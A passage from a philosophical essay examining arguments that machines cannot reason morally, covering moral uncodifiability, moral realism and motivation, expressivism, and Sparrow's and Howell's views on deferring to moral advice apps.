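Graff's argument against moral machines is more careful because it covers machines that follow rules and machines that learn separately. Graff asks only whether a machine could reliably do the right thing across a wide range of situations, not whether it could be a full moral agent. Graff argues that this reliability requires "moral sensitivity", the ability to recognise which features of a situation matter morally and how.

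Graff draws three features of this ability from the work of McDowell and other philosophers influenced by Aristotle. It cannot be put into rules. It is a practical skill, learned more through guided training than from facts. And it is partly perceptual, since we often recognise a duty as we recognise a face, without reasoning towards it.

Graff's main example is a robot that reminds an elderly patient to take his medicine. When he refuses, the robot must decide whether to alert his family. A programmer might give it a rule to alert them if missing the medicine would raise the risk of a lethal disease. But the right answer also depends on whether the patient can make rational decisions and on how he gets on with his family, who may be overbearing. The programmer could add the condition that the family's concern must be appropriate. Then the robot needs a rule for recognising appropriate concern,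 which people can show by their tone of voice, by how often they visit and in countless other ways.

This is a strong objection to building the robot from hand-written rules. Graff goes further and argues, following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, that some morally relevant features are unique. You owe your friend something because of the history you share, and no general rule could mention that history.

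However, a program can use facts about particular people as well as general rules. A care robot could keep a record of what has happened between this patient and this daughter, and apply a general method that would give different results for different families. Unique cases are also common outside morality. Most long sentences that people write have never been written before, and a chess game soon reaches a position that has never occurred. Nussbaum would add that a good friend does more than keep accurate records, because a good friend values the other person as irreplaceable. Valuing someone in this way may be essential to being a friend, but the robot only has to decide whether to telephone the patient's family.

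### Learning without a shared form of life

Graff accepts that neural networks might not need morality to be put into rules, because they can learn which features matter without anyone listing them. The objection to these machines draws on Wittgenstein's point about number series, that any finite set of examples can be extended in indefinitely many ways. People learning from a few moral examples mostly extend them in the same way, because they share a biology and an upbringing. When someone tells a child that it was wrong to take a toy, the child can imagine how the other child felt and hears the seriousness in the adult's voice. A network typically receives only a label such as "wrong", or a number for how wrong the act was. Because it does not share our form of life, it may learn the wrong lesson from the examples.

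Suppose the robot's patient must not eat gluten but sometimes forgets, and the robot has learned from examples to stop him from ordering foods that contain it. A person would understand that the aim is to prevent harm, but the robot may have learned only to react to anything shaped like bread. If gluten-free bread then comes on sale, the robot will needlessly stop him from buying it. Graff compares this to image recognition, where a change that people can hardly see may lead a network to label a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

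The robot would be misidentifying a loaf, which is a mistake but not obviously a moral one. A new kitchen assistant who had learned by watching and had never heard of gluten-free bread might do the same, and we would teach the assistant about bread, not right and wrong. The panda example is not about morality either.

Graff accepts that networks have learned to recognise images and produce language, which also seem impossible to put into rules, and gives two reasons why morality should be harder. First, moral situations are difficult to turn into training data, because a decision may depend on sights, sounds and shared memories. Second, society keeps changing, so a network will meet situations unlike any in its training. Recreational drones, for example, raised questions about privacy that older examples wouldn't have covered. Both are real difficulties for engineers, but language changes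 too, and a conversation can also depend on tone of voice and shared memories. The two reasons suggest that moral learning differs in degree from learning these other skills, because it needs more and better data.

Graff grants that a trained network could in principle do the right thing as often as good people do, or more often, and does not conclude that moral learning is impossible for a machine. But we couldn't know in advance that a network would do this. With people, we have evidence besides their record, such as the reasons they give and whether they seem to see the point when we correct them. Graff wrote that we cannot ask a network to imagine a situation from someone else's point of view. People can now ask language models to do this and get relevant answers, but how far those answers predict what a model will do later is a separate question.

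Like Weizenbaum's point about upbringing, and for the same reason, the lack of a shared form of life is no objection to simulating a particular adult.

### Practical wisdom as a power beyond programs

Groff and Symons take the objection to learning machines further in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* Their standard is Aristotle's practical wisdom, the ability to judge what to do in a particular situation. They grant for the sake of argument that a machine trained on many good decisions could reach the moral level of a nice teenager, who means well and usually behaves well. But they argue that it could not be wise, because wisdom requires knowing when to break a rule and which value should come first when two conflict. When the truth will hurt someone, for example, a wise person can judge whether honesty or kindness matters more in that case. They contrast this with Sparrow,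 a Google DeepMind chatbot whose training included 19 rules but gave it no way to decide between them when they conflicted.

People who claim that morality cannot be put into rules say that there is a short, simple rule for acting wisely, which is to do what a wise person would do. They say the difficulty is that a program would already have to be wise to follow it.

The claim about conflicting values is hard to defend as a general limit on trained machines. A network can learn from examples to give a consideration more weight in one context than in another, as Guarini's analysis illustrates. Groff and Symons would reply that such weights are arbitrary, unlike a wise person's. But a simulation of the wise person would give honesty and kindness the same weight she does. If her weighting is wise, it's hard to see why the same weighting would be arbitrary in the simulation, unless the objection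 is that a machine cannot understand what it is doing.

Their deeper answer is that practical wisdom is, by definition, a power that nobody can turn into a program. They recognise that this commits them to a metaphysics in which some powers cannot be reduced to regular sequences of events. Someone who accepts that metaphysics can reject the simulation premise. But their definition of wisdom is an assumption, and the examples of honesty and kindness don't establish it. It is also not obvious that this power would be confined to morality. Aristotle himself compared ethical decisions to those of doctors and navigators, who also have to consider what suits the occasion.

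### Adding, translating and joking

The other four abilities make it even harder to treat uncodifiability as the feature that sets moral reasoning apart. Graff reports that Stuart Hampshire, another philosopher in this tradition, compared moral skill to translating a text. A good translator knows many rules of grammar, but no rule settles whether a character in a novel should sound rude or merely blunt in English. Translators disagree about such choices and may be unable to explain their own. For decades, programmers gave computers dictionaries and hand-written rules for translation, with limited success. Computers became much better at it when they learned from large numbers of translated texts. If moral skill is like translation, this history is a reason to expect rule-based moral machines to fail, but not all moral machines.

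Arithmetic differs from translation because there is a formula for adding 2. McDowell also notes that mathematics has no hard cases of the moral kind, where argument runs out and someone can only say "But don't you see?" But he insists that mathematics, like morality, depends on a shared form of life, only less obviously. He needs this claim because he uses arithmetic to show that the dependence is harmless. So anyone who says that a machine cannot judge morally because it lacks our form of life has to explain why a calculator can continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 without it. Arithmetic is even uncodifiable in one sense, because of Gödel's theorem.

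Emotion is also hard to put into rules, since nobody can write down exactly which remarks will amuse a person or which dogs will frighten them. McDowell explains what a form of life is by quoting the philosopher Stanley Cavell's list of shared reactions, which includes a sense of humour. In law, which is part of non-moral thought, judges also face hard cases whose answers they cannot deduce from a rule. Uncodifiability may be real, but it extends well beyond morality, and translation programs show that it does not always prevent computation.

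### What a learner will do with a new case

Even so, the example of Wittgenstein's pupil poses a serious difficulty for anyone who trains a moral machine. Suppose a robot describes every situation by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient is confused and whether the family visits. There are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible situations. If its training covers 500 of them, there are 2⁵²⁴ ways to divide the other 524 into right and wrong, a number with 158 digits, and all of them fit the training data perfectly.

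Valiant's formula for the number of examples a learner needs gives a similar result. At the error rate and confidence used in the example about courage, a learner that considered every possible rule would need about 14,300 examples, although there are only 1,024 different situations. To learn from fewer examples, it would need built-in assumptions of the kind Stenseke inferred from the No Free Lunch theorem.

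McDowell would object to describing a human learner this way. He thinks teaching changes which similarities a pupil notices, and that the pupil doesn't have to guess a formula. But he too thinks people agree about new cases because they already react in similar ways. A network's tendencies come from its design and training data, and they may differ from ours in ways that show up only in unfamiliar situations.

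This is a reason to doubt that a machine will be reliable. Testers can reduce the doubt by trying the machine on cases unlike those in its training, but they can never remove it, because every test is finite. A person's record is finite too, so it can't remove doubt about the person, and someone who gives all the right reasons in the right tone may be a con artist. The same doubt arises for machines that make no moral decisions. A hospital that uses a program to translate its instructions for taking medicines has to ask how the program will handle a sentence unlike any in its training.

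## Moral truth and moral motivation

Testing a trained machine on new moral cases is useful only if the testers know the right answers. Cognitivists hold that a moral answer is right because it is true, and some think it is made true by something no instrument could detect. Cognitivists also have to explain why moral judgements seem to move people to act when most beliefs do not. Either feature might put moral reasoning beyond computation, unlike arithmetic, emotion, thought and language.

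### Facts with no effects

Many cognitivists are also moral realists, who believe in moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Non-naturalist realists add that these facts are not part of the natural world that science studies. The essay *the despair of normative realism bot* explains the view with the image of a "territory" of moral and similar facts, which our "map" of right and wrong is meant to match. On the usual version of non-naturalism, moral facts cause nothing. When someone kicks a dog, the pain makes the dog yelp, but the wrongness of the kick has no further effect on the dog or anyone watching.

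G. E. Moore gave the best-known argument for non-naturalism in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasure is good would be like asking whether pleasant things are pleasant, and anyone who understood the words would know the answer. But people who understand both words can still wonder whether some pleasures, such as enjoying a rival's failure, are good. Moore thought the question would stay open for any other natural property too, and he concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

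In 1740, David Hume made the related point that writers on morality move from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the step. An engineer may work out from facts about steel and weight that a bridge will collapse under a loaded lorry and that the driver will probably die. But to conclude that sending the lorry would be wrong, the engineer also needs a moral premise, such as that it is wrong to risk a driver's life for a delivery.

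A non-naturalist can combine these ideas into an argument against moral machines:

1. A machine's sensors and training data give it only natural facts.
2. No set of natural facts logically implies a moral fact, and no definition of the moral words closes the gap.
3. Moral facts have no effects, so no sensor could detect them.
4. So a machine could arrive at moral truths only by luck, or because people had given it true moral premises.

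This argument does not depend on how the machine works, so better hardware or more data would not help. Even a machine with a record of every atom's position would still have only natural facts.

### The brain's inputs

But the same argument applies to brains. A brain receives light, sound and chemicals, and it grew under the direction of genes. If wrongness has no effects, it has no effect on neurons. It would follow that people, too, reach moral truths only by luck or because others gave them true moral premises, and those others must have got their premises somehow.

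Either brains reach moral truths from natural inputs by some process, or nobody has moral knowledge. If there is such a process, a simulation of the brain would go through it too, so moral truth is beyond computers only if it is also beyond people.

The non-naturalist David Enoch has proposed an explanation of how our moral beliefs could tend to be true even though moral facts never influenced them. He argues that evolution led us to value survival, and that survival is at least somewhat good. Critics object that this assumes a moral truth in order to explain how we came to know moral truths. If the explanation works, it also works for a simulation of a person, because the simulation would have the values that evolution gave the original.

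Other non-naturalists say that we have rational insight, so that if we think carefully about cruelty, we can see that it is wrong, much as we can see that nothing is red and green all over. This helps the sceptic about machines only if the insight occurs outside the brain. If such an insight makes a person say "That's wrong," then neurons sometimes fire without a sufficient physical cause and the simulation premise is false, but nobody has observed such firing when people think about ethics. If the insight leaves the brain unchanged, it can't influence anything that people say or do, including what they say about morality.

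On a more modest view, someone who fully understands what cruelty is has enough reason to believe it is wrong, without any special contact with the moral fact. A sceptic could still deny that a simulation understands anything, but that is Searle's objection again, and it applies to all thought.

Moore's and Hume's arguments do not separate brains from machines either. A faithful simulation of Moore would find the question of whether pleasure is good just as open as he did. Many philosophers also doubt that we can learn much about properties from open questions. Someone can understand the words "water" and "H₂O" and still wonder whether water is H₂O, although they are the same thing. The philosopher Charles Pigden has pointed out that a gap like Hume's exists for every subject, since premises that don't mention hedgehogs imply nothing of interest about hedgehogs. A program can reason about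 hedgehogs once it has some premises about them, and it can acquire moral premises too. It is harder to explain how anyone knows which moral premises are true.

### Moral facts and numbers

Numbers are also supposed to lie outside the causal world, yet a pocket calculator correctly gives 5 as the sum of 2 and 3. A machine can therefore give true answers about things it has no causal contact with.

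The calculator can do this because people designed it to follow the rules of arithmetic, so we still need to explain how people got those rules right. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised this problem in 1973. Hartry Field later turned it into a challenge to explain why mathematicians' beliefs match the facts about objects that cannot affect them. Field thinks that if such an explanation seems impossible even in principle, we have a reason to give up the beliefs. Moral realists face a very similar challenge. If the two challenges are equally serious, a cognitivist who accepts that computers can do arithmetic cannot argue that ethics is beyond computation because moral facts have no effects.

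Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, argues that ethics is no worse off than mathematics, and may be better off. On his view, having proofs doesn't give mathematics an advantage, because a proof shows only that a theorem follows from certain axioms, and we could derive moral conclusions from moral axioms in the same way. Mathematical axioms also aren't always obvious. Mathematicians may accept one because it yields theorems they already find plausible, much as moral philosophers adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium.

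Mathematicians also disagree about fundamentals. Hermann Weyl rejected a principle on which calculus rests, and Edward Nelson rejected the axiom that every natural number has a successor. Few people are involved in such disputes, but few have any view on these questions, and Clarke-Doane thinks the relevant measure is the proportion of people with a view who disagree. Both mathematics and morality also have claims that almost nobody denies, such as that 1 + 1 = 2 and that burning babies for fun is wrong.

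Moral facts seem easier to know about than mathematical facts in one respect. "2 is prime" is about a number, which has no effects, whereas "Osama bin Laden was wicked" is about a man, who had many, even if the property of wickedness has none. Clarke-Doane compares this property to that of being a restaurant. People cook, serve and pay, and these activities have effects. The fact that the place is a restaurant arguably adds none of its own, yet nobody finds it mysterious that we can recognise restaurants.

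One might reply that once we know who cooks, serves and pays in a place, the meaning of the word "restaurant" settles whether it is one. If Moore's argument is right, the meaning of "wicked" doesn't settle whether an act is wicked, even once we know the other facts about it. Clarke-Doane answers that we can still intelligibly doubt whether there are any restaurants, since some metaphysicians think that only particles exist. That doubt seems less serious than the moral one, because it wouldn't stop anyone from finding a place to eat, whereas a mistake about which acts are wicked could lead someone to commit one.

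Simple arithmetic may also have an advantage that higher mathematics lacks. The philosopher Richard Joyce argues that we can't explain why evolution favoured the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 without assuming that the belief is true. For instance, a creature that thought 1 + 1 = 0 might see one lion to its left and one to its right, conclude that there were no lions, leave its hiding place and get eaten. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, replies that the creature's fate depends on a fact about lions. If there is exactly one on the left and exactly one on the right, then there are exactly two in all, which a logician can state without referring to numbers.

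The reply may be correct, but it is of limited use against the sceptic about moral machines. People who build a calculator can check its answers by counting coins in a till, even if this doesn't settle whether numbers exist. It is much harder to find a similar check for moral answers. Gilbert Harman similarly argued that science relies on mathematics but never seems to need moral principles. Clarke-Doane responds that science needs only part of mathematics, but that part presumably includes the everyday sums that the sceptic concedes to computers.

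Berry, in *(Probably) Not Companions in Guilt*, identifies a deeper difference. Mathematicians are free to choose what to study. They could study a system like the natural numbers but without 17, and whatever they proved would be true of that system, though probably not very interesting. According to many current philosophies of mathematics, nearly every coherent description of a structure yields mathematical truths, so mathematicians need only start from coherent descriptions and reason correctly from them to be right.

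Moral realists can't say this about ethics. If another society thinks it permissible to torture prisoners for entertainment, a realist says its members are wrong, not that they are right about some other property that matters just as much. The realist has to explain how people could have found the true moral code among all the coherent ones. Berry claims that mathematics has a promising explanation of this kind and ethics does not, but doesn't claim that one is impossible for ethics. Jonas (2019) similarly argues in *Mathematical and moral disagreement* that realists can accept deep disagreement more easily in mathematics, where different axioms may be true of different structures.

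Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, also concludes that morality and mathematics differ, though not in how well we can know about them. In Euclid's geometry, exactly one line through a given point is parallel to a given line. Other geometries have none or many, and pure mathematics can include them all. But someone deciding whether to kill one person to save five has to do one or the other. Clarke-Doane argues that such practical questions need a single answer because they are not questions about facts. Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, doubts that having to choose makes so much difference, since a person can take a stand without thinking it matches some special fact everybody else has missed.

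If Berry is right about mathematics, ethics differs from arithmetic in that a merely consistent machine could discover truths of pure mathematics but would have no particular reason to discover moral ones. A merely consistent person would be in the same position. The difference makes moral truth harder for everyone to reach, and gives us no reason to think that a brain reaches it in a way that a simulation could not.

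The difference also extends beyond ethics. Clarke-Doane groups moral questions with questions about beauty, prudence and what we ought to believe. A doctor who judges that a test result is a good reason to suspect cancer is answering a question about what we ought to believe, so the difference doesn't separate morality from the rest of thought.

### Moral facts that a machine might detect

A naturalist rejects the third step of the argument against moral machines. Naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, or consist entirely of them, as facts about history and psychology do. The moral microscope that Frank and Klincewicz imagined would then be a scientific instrument. It might detect effects of moral properties that people overlook, or avoid common distortions, such as caring less about each victim as the number of victims grows.

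A machine built to discover moral facts would be hard to test. *Making Metaethics Work for AI* (Klincewicz and Frank, 2018) compares it to a device for discovering facts about molecules. Chemists can test a theory's predictions about a molecule by experiment, but in ethics such experiments are more controversial and harder even to imagine. If the machine advised a hospital to give a liver to one patient when accepted norms favoured another, the doctors would have no obvious way to tell whether it had discovered a moral fact or made a mistake. Realists also differ on method. Some would look for the best overall fit among all our beliefs, while others would reason from a few basic moral beliefs. The engineers would have to choose between these methods before building the machine.

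This is a good reason not to obey such a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine's answers would be false. We would have the same difficulty with a person who claimed exceptional moral insight. We can also catch some mistakes without knowing the right answer. Klincewicz and Frank describe an experiment about a disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. When people were told that one programme would save 200 people for certain and another had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, they tended to choose the first. When the same programmes were described as 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, people tended to choose the gamble. Unless the two programmes are equally good, a machine that changed its advice with the wording would be wrong at least once.

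Constructivists think that moral truths are the results of a procedure, such as working out which principles everyone would agree to under fair conditions. A machine would then have to carry out the procedure rather than detect anything. If the procedure has a finite number of definite steps, a computer could do this in principle, though perhaps too slowly to be useful. If it requires people to be more rational or better informed than anyone could be, we can only estimate the result, and a simulation of us would make the same estimates.

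Kantian constructivists, such as Christine Korsgaard, think moral requirements follow simply from being a rational agent. If they are right, immoral principles involve a kind of incoherence. Berry's contrast with mathematics would then largely disappear, because a machine could discover moral truths by looking for incoherence. Berry regards this Kantian project as very controversial.

### Three claims about motivation

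Even if a machine could form true moral beliefs, it might not care about them. Someone who believes that 7 is prime need not be inclined to do anything about it, but if you tell us that eating meat is wrong and then order a steak without the slightest reluctance, we may doubt that you meant it. Michael Smith presented the resulting difficulty for cognitivists in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Put simply, it consists of three claims:

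1. Moral judgements are beliefs.
2. Moral judgements motivate people by themselves.
3. Beliefs do not motivate people by themselves.

Each claim is plausible, but they can't all be true. The second is called internalism, and it allows for weakness of will, since a person may be motivated to keep a promise and still break it. The third comes from Hume, who thought beliefs move us only in combination with desires. Believing there is bread in the kitchen won't make you go and get it unless you want some.

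The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* supports the third claim with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries can be an inventory of what is in a shop or a shopping list. If the shop has no tea, an inventory that includes tea is wrong and needs correcting, but a shopping list that includes tea is not wrong. Beliefs are like inventories because we want them to fit the world, while desires are like shopping lists because we want the world to fit them.

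Cognitivists accept the first claim, so they have to reject or qualify one of the others. Some of their solutions require a machine to have something like goals. Frank and Klincewicz think internalism would make moral machines far harder to build. They find it mysterious what motivation could be for an AI, which in their view can behave but cannot act on its own.

Externalists reject the second claim and say that a moral judgement motivates only people who also have a suitable desire, such as wanting to be a good person. The handout on David Brink in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* mentions the amoralist, an imaginary person who makes moral judgements and is unmoved by them. Psychopaths may be real examples. Internalists reply that when psychopaths call an act wrong, they mean only that other people call it wrong. If externalists are right, a moral belief by itself motivates no more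 than a belief about a bridge does, and motivation gives no reason to think that moral judgement is beyond computation.

Smith himself tried to keep a version of all three claims. He proposed that to judge an act right is to believe that we would want to do it if we were fully rational. Someone who believes this and still has no desire to do the act is irrational, so in a rational person the belief produces the desire. Action still requires a desire, as Hume thought, but the desire need not exist before the belief.

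A system with goals could work this way. A care robot might weigh a patient's health at 8 and his privacy at 2, conclude that a better-informed version of itself would weigh privacy at 5, and change the weight. The routine that changes the weights need not be one of the goals that the robot weighs, although some critics will say that the robot must already have wanted to match its better-informed self. The same question arises about people, who may or may not have a standing desire to be rational, and a program could represent either answer.

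McDowell rejects the third claim. When a kind person notices that a friend is in trouble, her way of seeing the situation is enough to move her to act, without a separate desire to be kind. Margaret Little has also defended such motivating beliefs. Philosophers sometimes call these states "besires", because each would be both a belief and a desire.

Smith objected that nothing could fit both of Anscombe's descriptions, because a belief ought to change when the facts don't match it, while a desire ought to stay. The usual answer is that the belief and the desire are about different things. The kind person believes that her friend needs comfort and wants her friend to get it. The whole state can end if the friend turns out to be fine, but otherwise it remains until somebody provides the comfort. A further objection is that people with depression may still believe they ought to help a friend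 but feel no inclination to, which suggests that the belief and the desire were separate. McDowell's defenders can say that a depressed person no longer sees the friend's trouble in quite the same way.

States that both represent a fact and prompt action are common in simple systems. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's example is the honeybee's dance, which shows other bees where the nectar is and sends them there. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature of the room and so switches the heating on. Storing facts and goals separately takes a more elaborate machine. McDowell would rightly object that a thermostat does not see anything as a reason, but a simulation of the kind person would be much more than a thermostat. It would include a state that arose when the simulated person noticed the trouble and that led her to go and help.

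McDowell adds that for a virtuous person, a moral demand silences the attractions of doing something else, meaning that they stop counting as reasons at all instead of merely being outweighed. This is easy to program. A route planner, for example, removes closed roads before it compares routes, so the shortness of a closed road has no effect on its choice.

The source of a machine's goals may matter too. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, sets three conditions for an AI to have an ethics of its own. It must be able to work out moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. A self-driving car that avoids pedestrians doesn't meet the second condition, because its programmers supplied the rule. Lu compares the car with the chess computer Deep Blue, which relied heavily on its designers' knowledge of chess, and contrasts it with AlphaGo, whose successors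 learned from games against themselves and found strategies that human players now study.

Most people also get their first moral principles from others and make them their own by thinking about them later. Lu's conditions concern what a system can do, so a simulation of an adult who had done this would meet them. Lu leaves open whether full moral responsibility also requires consciousness.

Emotions can motivate people, just as moral judgements can. Someone who is afraid of a dog sees it as dangerous and wants to get away, and this belief and desire are at least as hard to separate as the kind person's. Prudential judgements motivate too, since we would be puzzled by someone who sincerely said "I really ought to see a dentist" but had no inclination to go. Motivation does distinguish ethics from arithmetic, as Clarke-Doane notes, but a feature that explains why only moral reasoning might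 be beyond computation must also distinguish it from emotion, thought and language.

### The expressivist's solution

Expressivism, the main modern form of non-cognitivism, solves Smith's problem by rejecting the first claim. Expressivists say that a moral judgement motivates by itself because it is an attitude such as disapproval, not a belief. This also removes the problem about moral facts, since disapproval does not have to match a moral reality, and a machine could not overlook moral facts if there were none. Klincewicz and Frank say that an AI built on anti-realist assumptions would be like an automated food critic, whose sophisticated opinions are ultimately a matter of taste. They ask why anyone would want one. That is a reasonable question for engineers, but it presupposes that the machine is possible.

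Expressivism has a well-known difficulty with logic, which Peter Geach raised by developing an idea of Gottlob Frege's. MIT OpenCourseWare gives this example: if lying is wrong, then lying to your little brother is wrong; lying is wrong; therefore, lying to your little brother is wrong. The argument is plainly valid, but a person who asserts the first premise has not disapproved of anything. If "wrong" expresses disapproval in the second premise and does something else in the first, the argument relies on an ambiguity.

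One expressivist answer is that the first sentence expresses disapproval of condemning lying in general while tolerating lies to one's brother. Someone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion then has attitudes that clash. Whether such a clash is a contradiction remains controversial. But cognitivists and expressivists agree that people can follow the argument, and if people do this by comparing attitudes, a program that simulates those attitudes can compare them too.

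An expressivist who has granted that computers can simulate emotions and plans therefore has no exemption left for moral judgement.

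## The claim that a moral decision belongs to one person

Perhaps nobody can make a moral decision for you as they could do a sum for you. A cognitivist could accept this and still hold that moral questions have true answers. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues from this difference that no machine will be able to reason ethically. He directly contrasts moral decisions with arithmetic, so his argument is a good candidate for showing that morality has a separating feature.

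### Adam, Brian and Charles

Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Zack left no instructions. As a utilitarian philosopher, he argued that people should do what is best for the greatest number, but he often put his own family first. Adam loves him and is torn. A friend tells Adam about an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that can reproduce the advice a panel of experts would give. Adam consults it, follows its advice and sleeps well that night.

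Brian wants to know what it would cost to pay off a mortgage. He struggles with compound interest, so he uses an app that an accountant friend recommends. Charles's car makes a funny noise and sometimes won't start. He takes it to a garage that a friend trusts and acts on the engineer's advice without further thought.

Sparrow thinks that Brian and Charles behave sensibly and might be foolish to ignore the advice. If it turns out to be wrong, they can tell themselves that they made the right choice given what they knew. Adam can't console himself this way. The decision was his, though he would like to think that the app made it, and any remorse he comes to feel will be about what he did. Sparrow also finds Adam's thinking shallow, a criticism he thinks makes no sense when applied to a sum or an engine.

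Sparrow does not regard ethics as a matter of opinion. If every answer were equally good, Adam would have nothing to be torn about. Sparrow also accepts that Adam can take advice. Adam could ask the doctors what Zack's life would be like, or ask a philosopher to explain a useful concept, and he might learn most from someone who had faced the same decision, but he would still have to decide for himself.

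Brian's choice could become a moral one too if it put his family's home at risk. Sparrow answers that the moral side of the decision would then belong to Brian, though anyone could still do the calculation.

### Authority, time and remorse

Sparrow takes this view of ethics from Raimond Gaita, an Australian philosopher who once taught him. On this view, reasoning about a moral question is always reasoning by a particular person, whose character and history affect what counts as reasoning well.

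In *Good and Evil*, Gaita (2004) explains part of this by comparing two kinds of sentimentality. If a biologist describes animals sentimentally, we can check whether the description is false, and the sentimentality only helps explain the mistake. But if someone lights a candle on every anniversary of a dog's death and thinks this expresses something deep, Gaita thinks the sentimentality is itself what is wrong with that thought. "Shallow" and "sentimental" can therefore describe ways of being wrong about a moral matter as well as causes of error.

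Gaita also thinks that moral advice depends on who gives it. A scientist who has lost interest in science can still report a result with authority, but we wouldn't seek moral advice from someone morally jaded. If a deeply bitter friend asks for your help and you are too weary to respond to his bitterness, Gaita says you have nothing to say to him, even if your past thoughts on the subject were true and relevant. It would be absurd to leave him an article you had published about it.

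You would lack what Sparrow calls moral authority. The same sentence can be profound when it comes from someone who has lived by it and banal when it is printed on a tea towel. He concludes that a machine could advise Adam only as a book could. The machine has not led a life that might show it understands what is at stake, and it has no face or body to help people tell wisdom from glibness.

Becoming wise also takes time. Gaita remarks that there are no "moral whizz-kids", and he doesn't think this is only because people learn slowly. In his view, nobody could give a being wisdom "in a flash", however clever it was, because wisdom involves a truthful relation to one's own past as well as knowledge of true propositions.

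Gaita describes remorse as a pained realisation of what it means to have wronged someone. He gives the example of a Dutch woman who sheltered three Jews during the war. She told them to leave because she was also involved in a plot to kill Hitler, which would have ended if they were discovered. All three were dead within days. She later said that she hated Hitler for many things, but most of all for making her a murderess.

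For Sparrow, a machine could face a moral decision, and the decision could be its own, only if we could make sense of the machine feeling remorse for it. We would have to be able to tell its real remorse from pretence, as we do with people by their faces, voices and conduct. He struggles to imagine that any machine could meet this condition.

### Google Morals

Many philosophers with no particular interest in machines would share Sparrow's unease about Adam. They discuss it as a problem of moral deference, which means holding a moral belief because somebody else holds it. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined Google Morals, an app that answers any moral question. Howell is comfortable relying on Google Maps, but thinks there would be something wrong with relying on Google Morals, even if we knew its answers were correct.

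*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes a puzzle that Sarah McGrath raised for moral realists in 2011. Nobody finds it suspicious if Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia only because a geography expert told him so. If there are moral facts too, it is hard to see why he shouldn't take an expert's word for those. A cognitivist therefore needs to explain why people are uneasy about moral deference in a way that is compatible with moral truth.

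One such explanation is that deference doesn't give people understanding. If someone tells you only that it would be wrong to send the loaded lorry across the bridge, you may then know that it would be wrong, but Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, says that understanding why takes six abilities. Two are following an explanation and giving one in your own words. Two more are concluding that sending the lorry would be wrong because the bridge would collapse and kill the driver, and giving that reason when you have only the verdict. The last two are doing each of these in a similar case, such as that of an overloaded ferry. People develop these abilities through practice, and can seldom get them just by hearing the answer. Hills adds that a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

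Howell thinks a person who defers to others about morality lacks more than understanding. He imagines Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, and who has to ask Google whether it is bad to cause unnecessary pain. With a few such answers, Urkel can work out and explain everything else. Ursula is poor at explaining anything, but she reliably does the right thing and has appropriate feelings about it. Howell finds something admirable in Ursula that Urkel lacks. On this account, deference is troubling because it produces beliefs cut off from the feelings, motives and habits that make up a good character. The fault is in the person, not the act of deferring, which may often be the best thing to do.

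Howell also considers a case of deference to oneself, in which a woman with amnesia discovers that she used to believe abortion was wrong and adopts the belief again for that reason alone. This seems as odd as relying on Google Morals, although nobody else is involved. The problem in both cases seems to be that the belief is unconnected to the rest of the person's present outlook, not that it came from a machine or a stranger.

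The best argument for relying on other people's moral judgement is that our own mistakes can harm others. Hills recounts an example from the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, who opposes sexism but recognises only flagrant instances of it. When women he knows call a man sexist and Peter can't see why, Jones thinks he should believe them. David Enoch argues more generally in *Moral Deference* that, other things being equal, we ought to minimise our risk of acting wrongly, so we sometimes have a duty to defer to a moral expert. If Peter is right about such cases six times in ten and the women are right nine times in ten, he makes four times as many harmful mistakes by relying on his own judgement as he would by deferring to theirs.

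Hills thinks deference is usually less than ideal but accepts that some people should defer. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that, even if testimony gives us knowledge without understanding, we wouldn't necessarily understand more by ignoring it. Hills also thinks Howell overstates how isolated a belief must be when it comes from someone else. Someone who learns from a friend that it is right to help the needy may be moved to do so, and the belief may fit well with the rest of their beliefs.

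Sparrow holds that ethics doesn't allow calculations of reliability, so he could reply that Peter can judge how reliable the women are but nobody can do this for a moral adviser in general. That seems too strong. As Howell points out, we can test an adviser on moral questions we can answer and then consult the same adviser about harder ones. This test can mislead us, as can the one Charles's friend used to choose a garage.

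### What Adam got wrong

Adam would have been just as shallow if he had telephoned the panel of ethicists instead and done what they said without another thought. His fault lies in how he used the advice, whether it came from people or from a program, and does not imply that the advice was bad. Sparrow agrees that Adam's question has right and wrong answers, and the app may have given a right one. So the case supports the claim that Adam should not delegate the decision, but not the claim that a program cannot work out the right answer, which a cognitivist needs in order to put moral reasoning beyond computation.

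Sparrow says that two people in the same outward circumstances may face different dilemmas because their characters and histories differ. A program could account for this if it had information about Adam's life as well as Zack's medical condition. The right answer would then depend on two inputs, the situation and the person, and adding an input doesn't by itself make a function uncomputable.

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, a direct reply to Sparrow, changes the story. In this version, an AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide about his father, and time is running out. He considers tossing a coin, but that seems flippant. He reasons that he knew his father best and that Hal knows him best, so he takes Hal's advice, accepting that he will have to live with the outcome. Gogoshin expects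 few of us to criticise this Adam.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, had already proposed software of this kind. Users would answer questions about their values, and the software would then recommend, for instance, which eggs to buy if they cared about animal welfare. All its advice would take the form "if these are your principles, do this". Howell would consider this one of the less troubling kinds of deference, because the advice comes from values the person already has.

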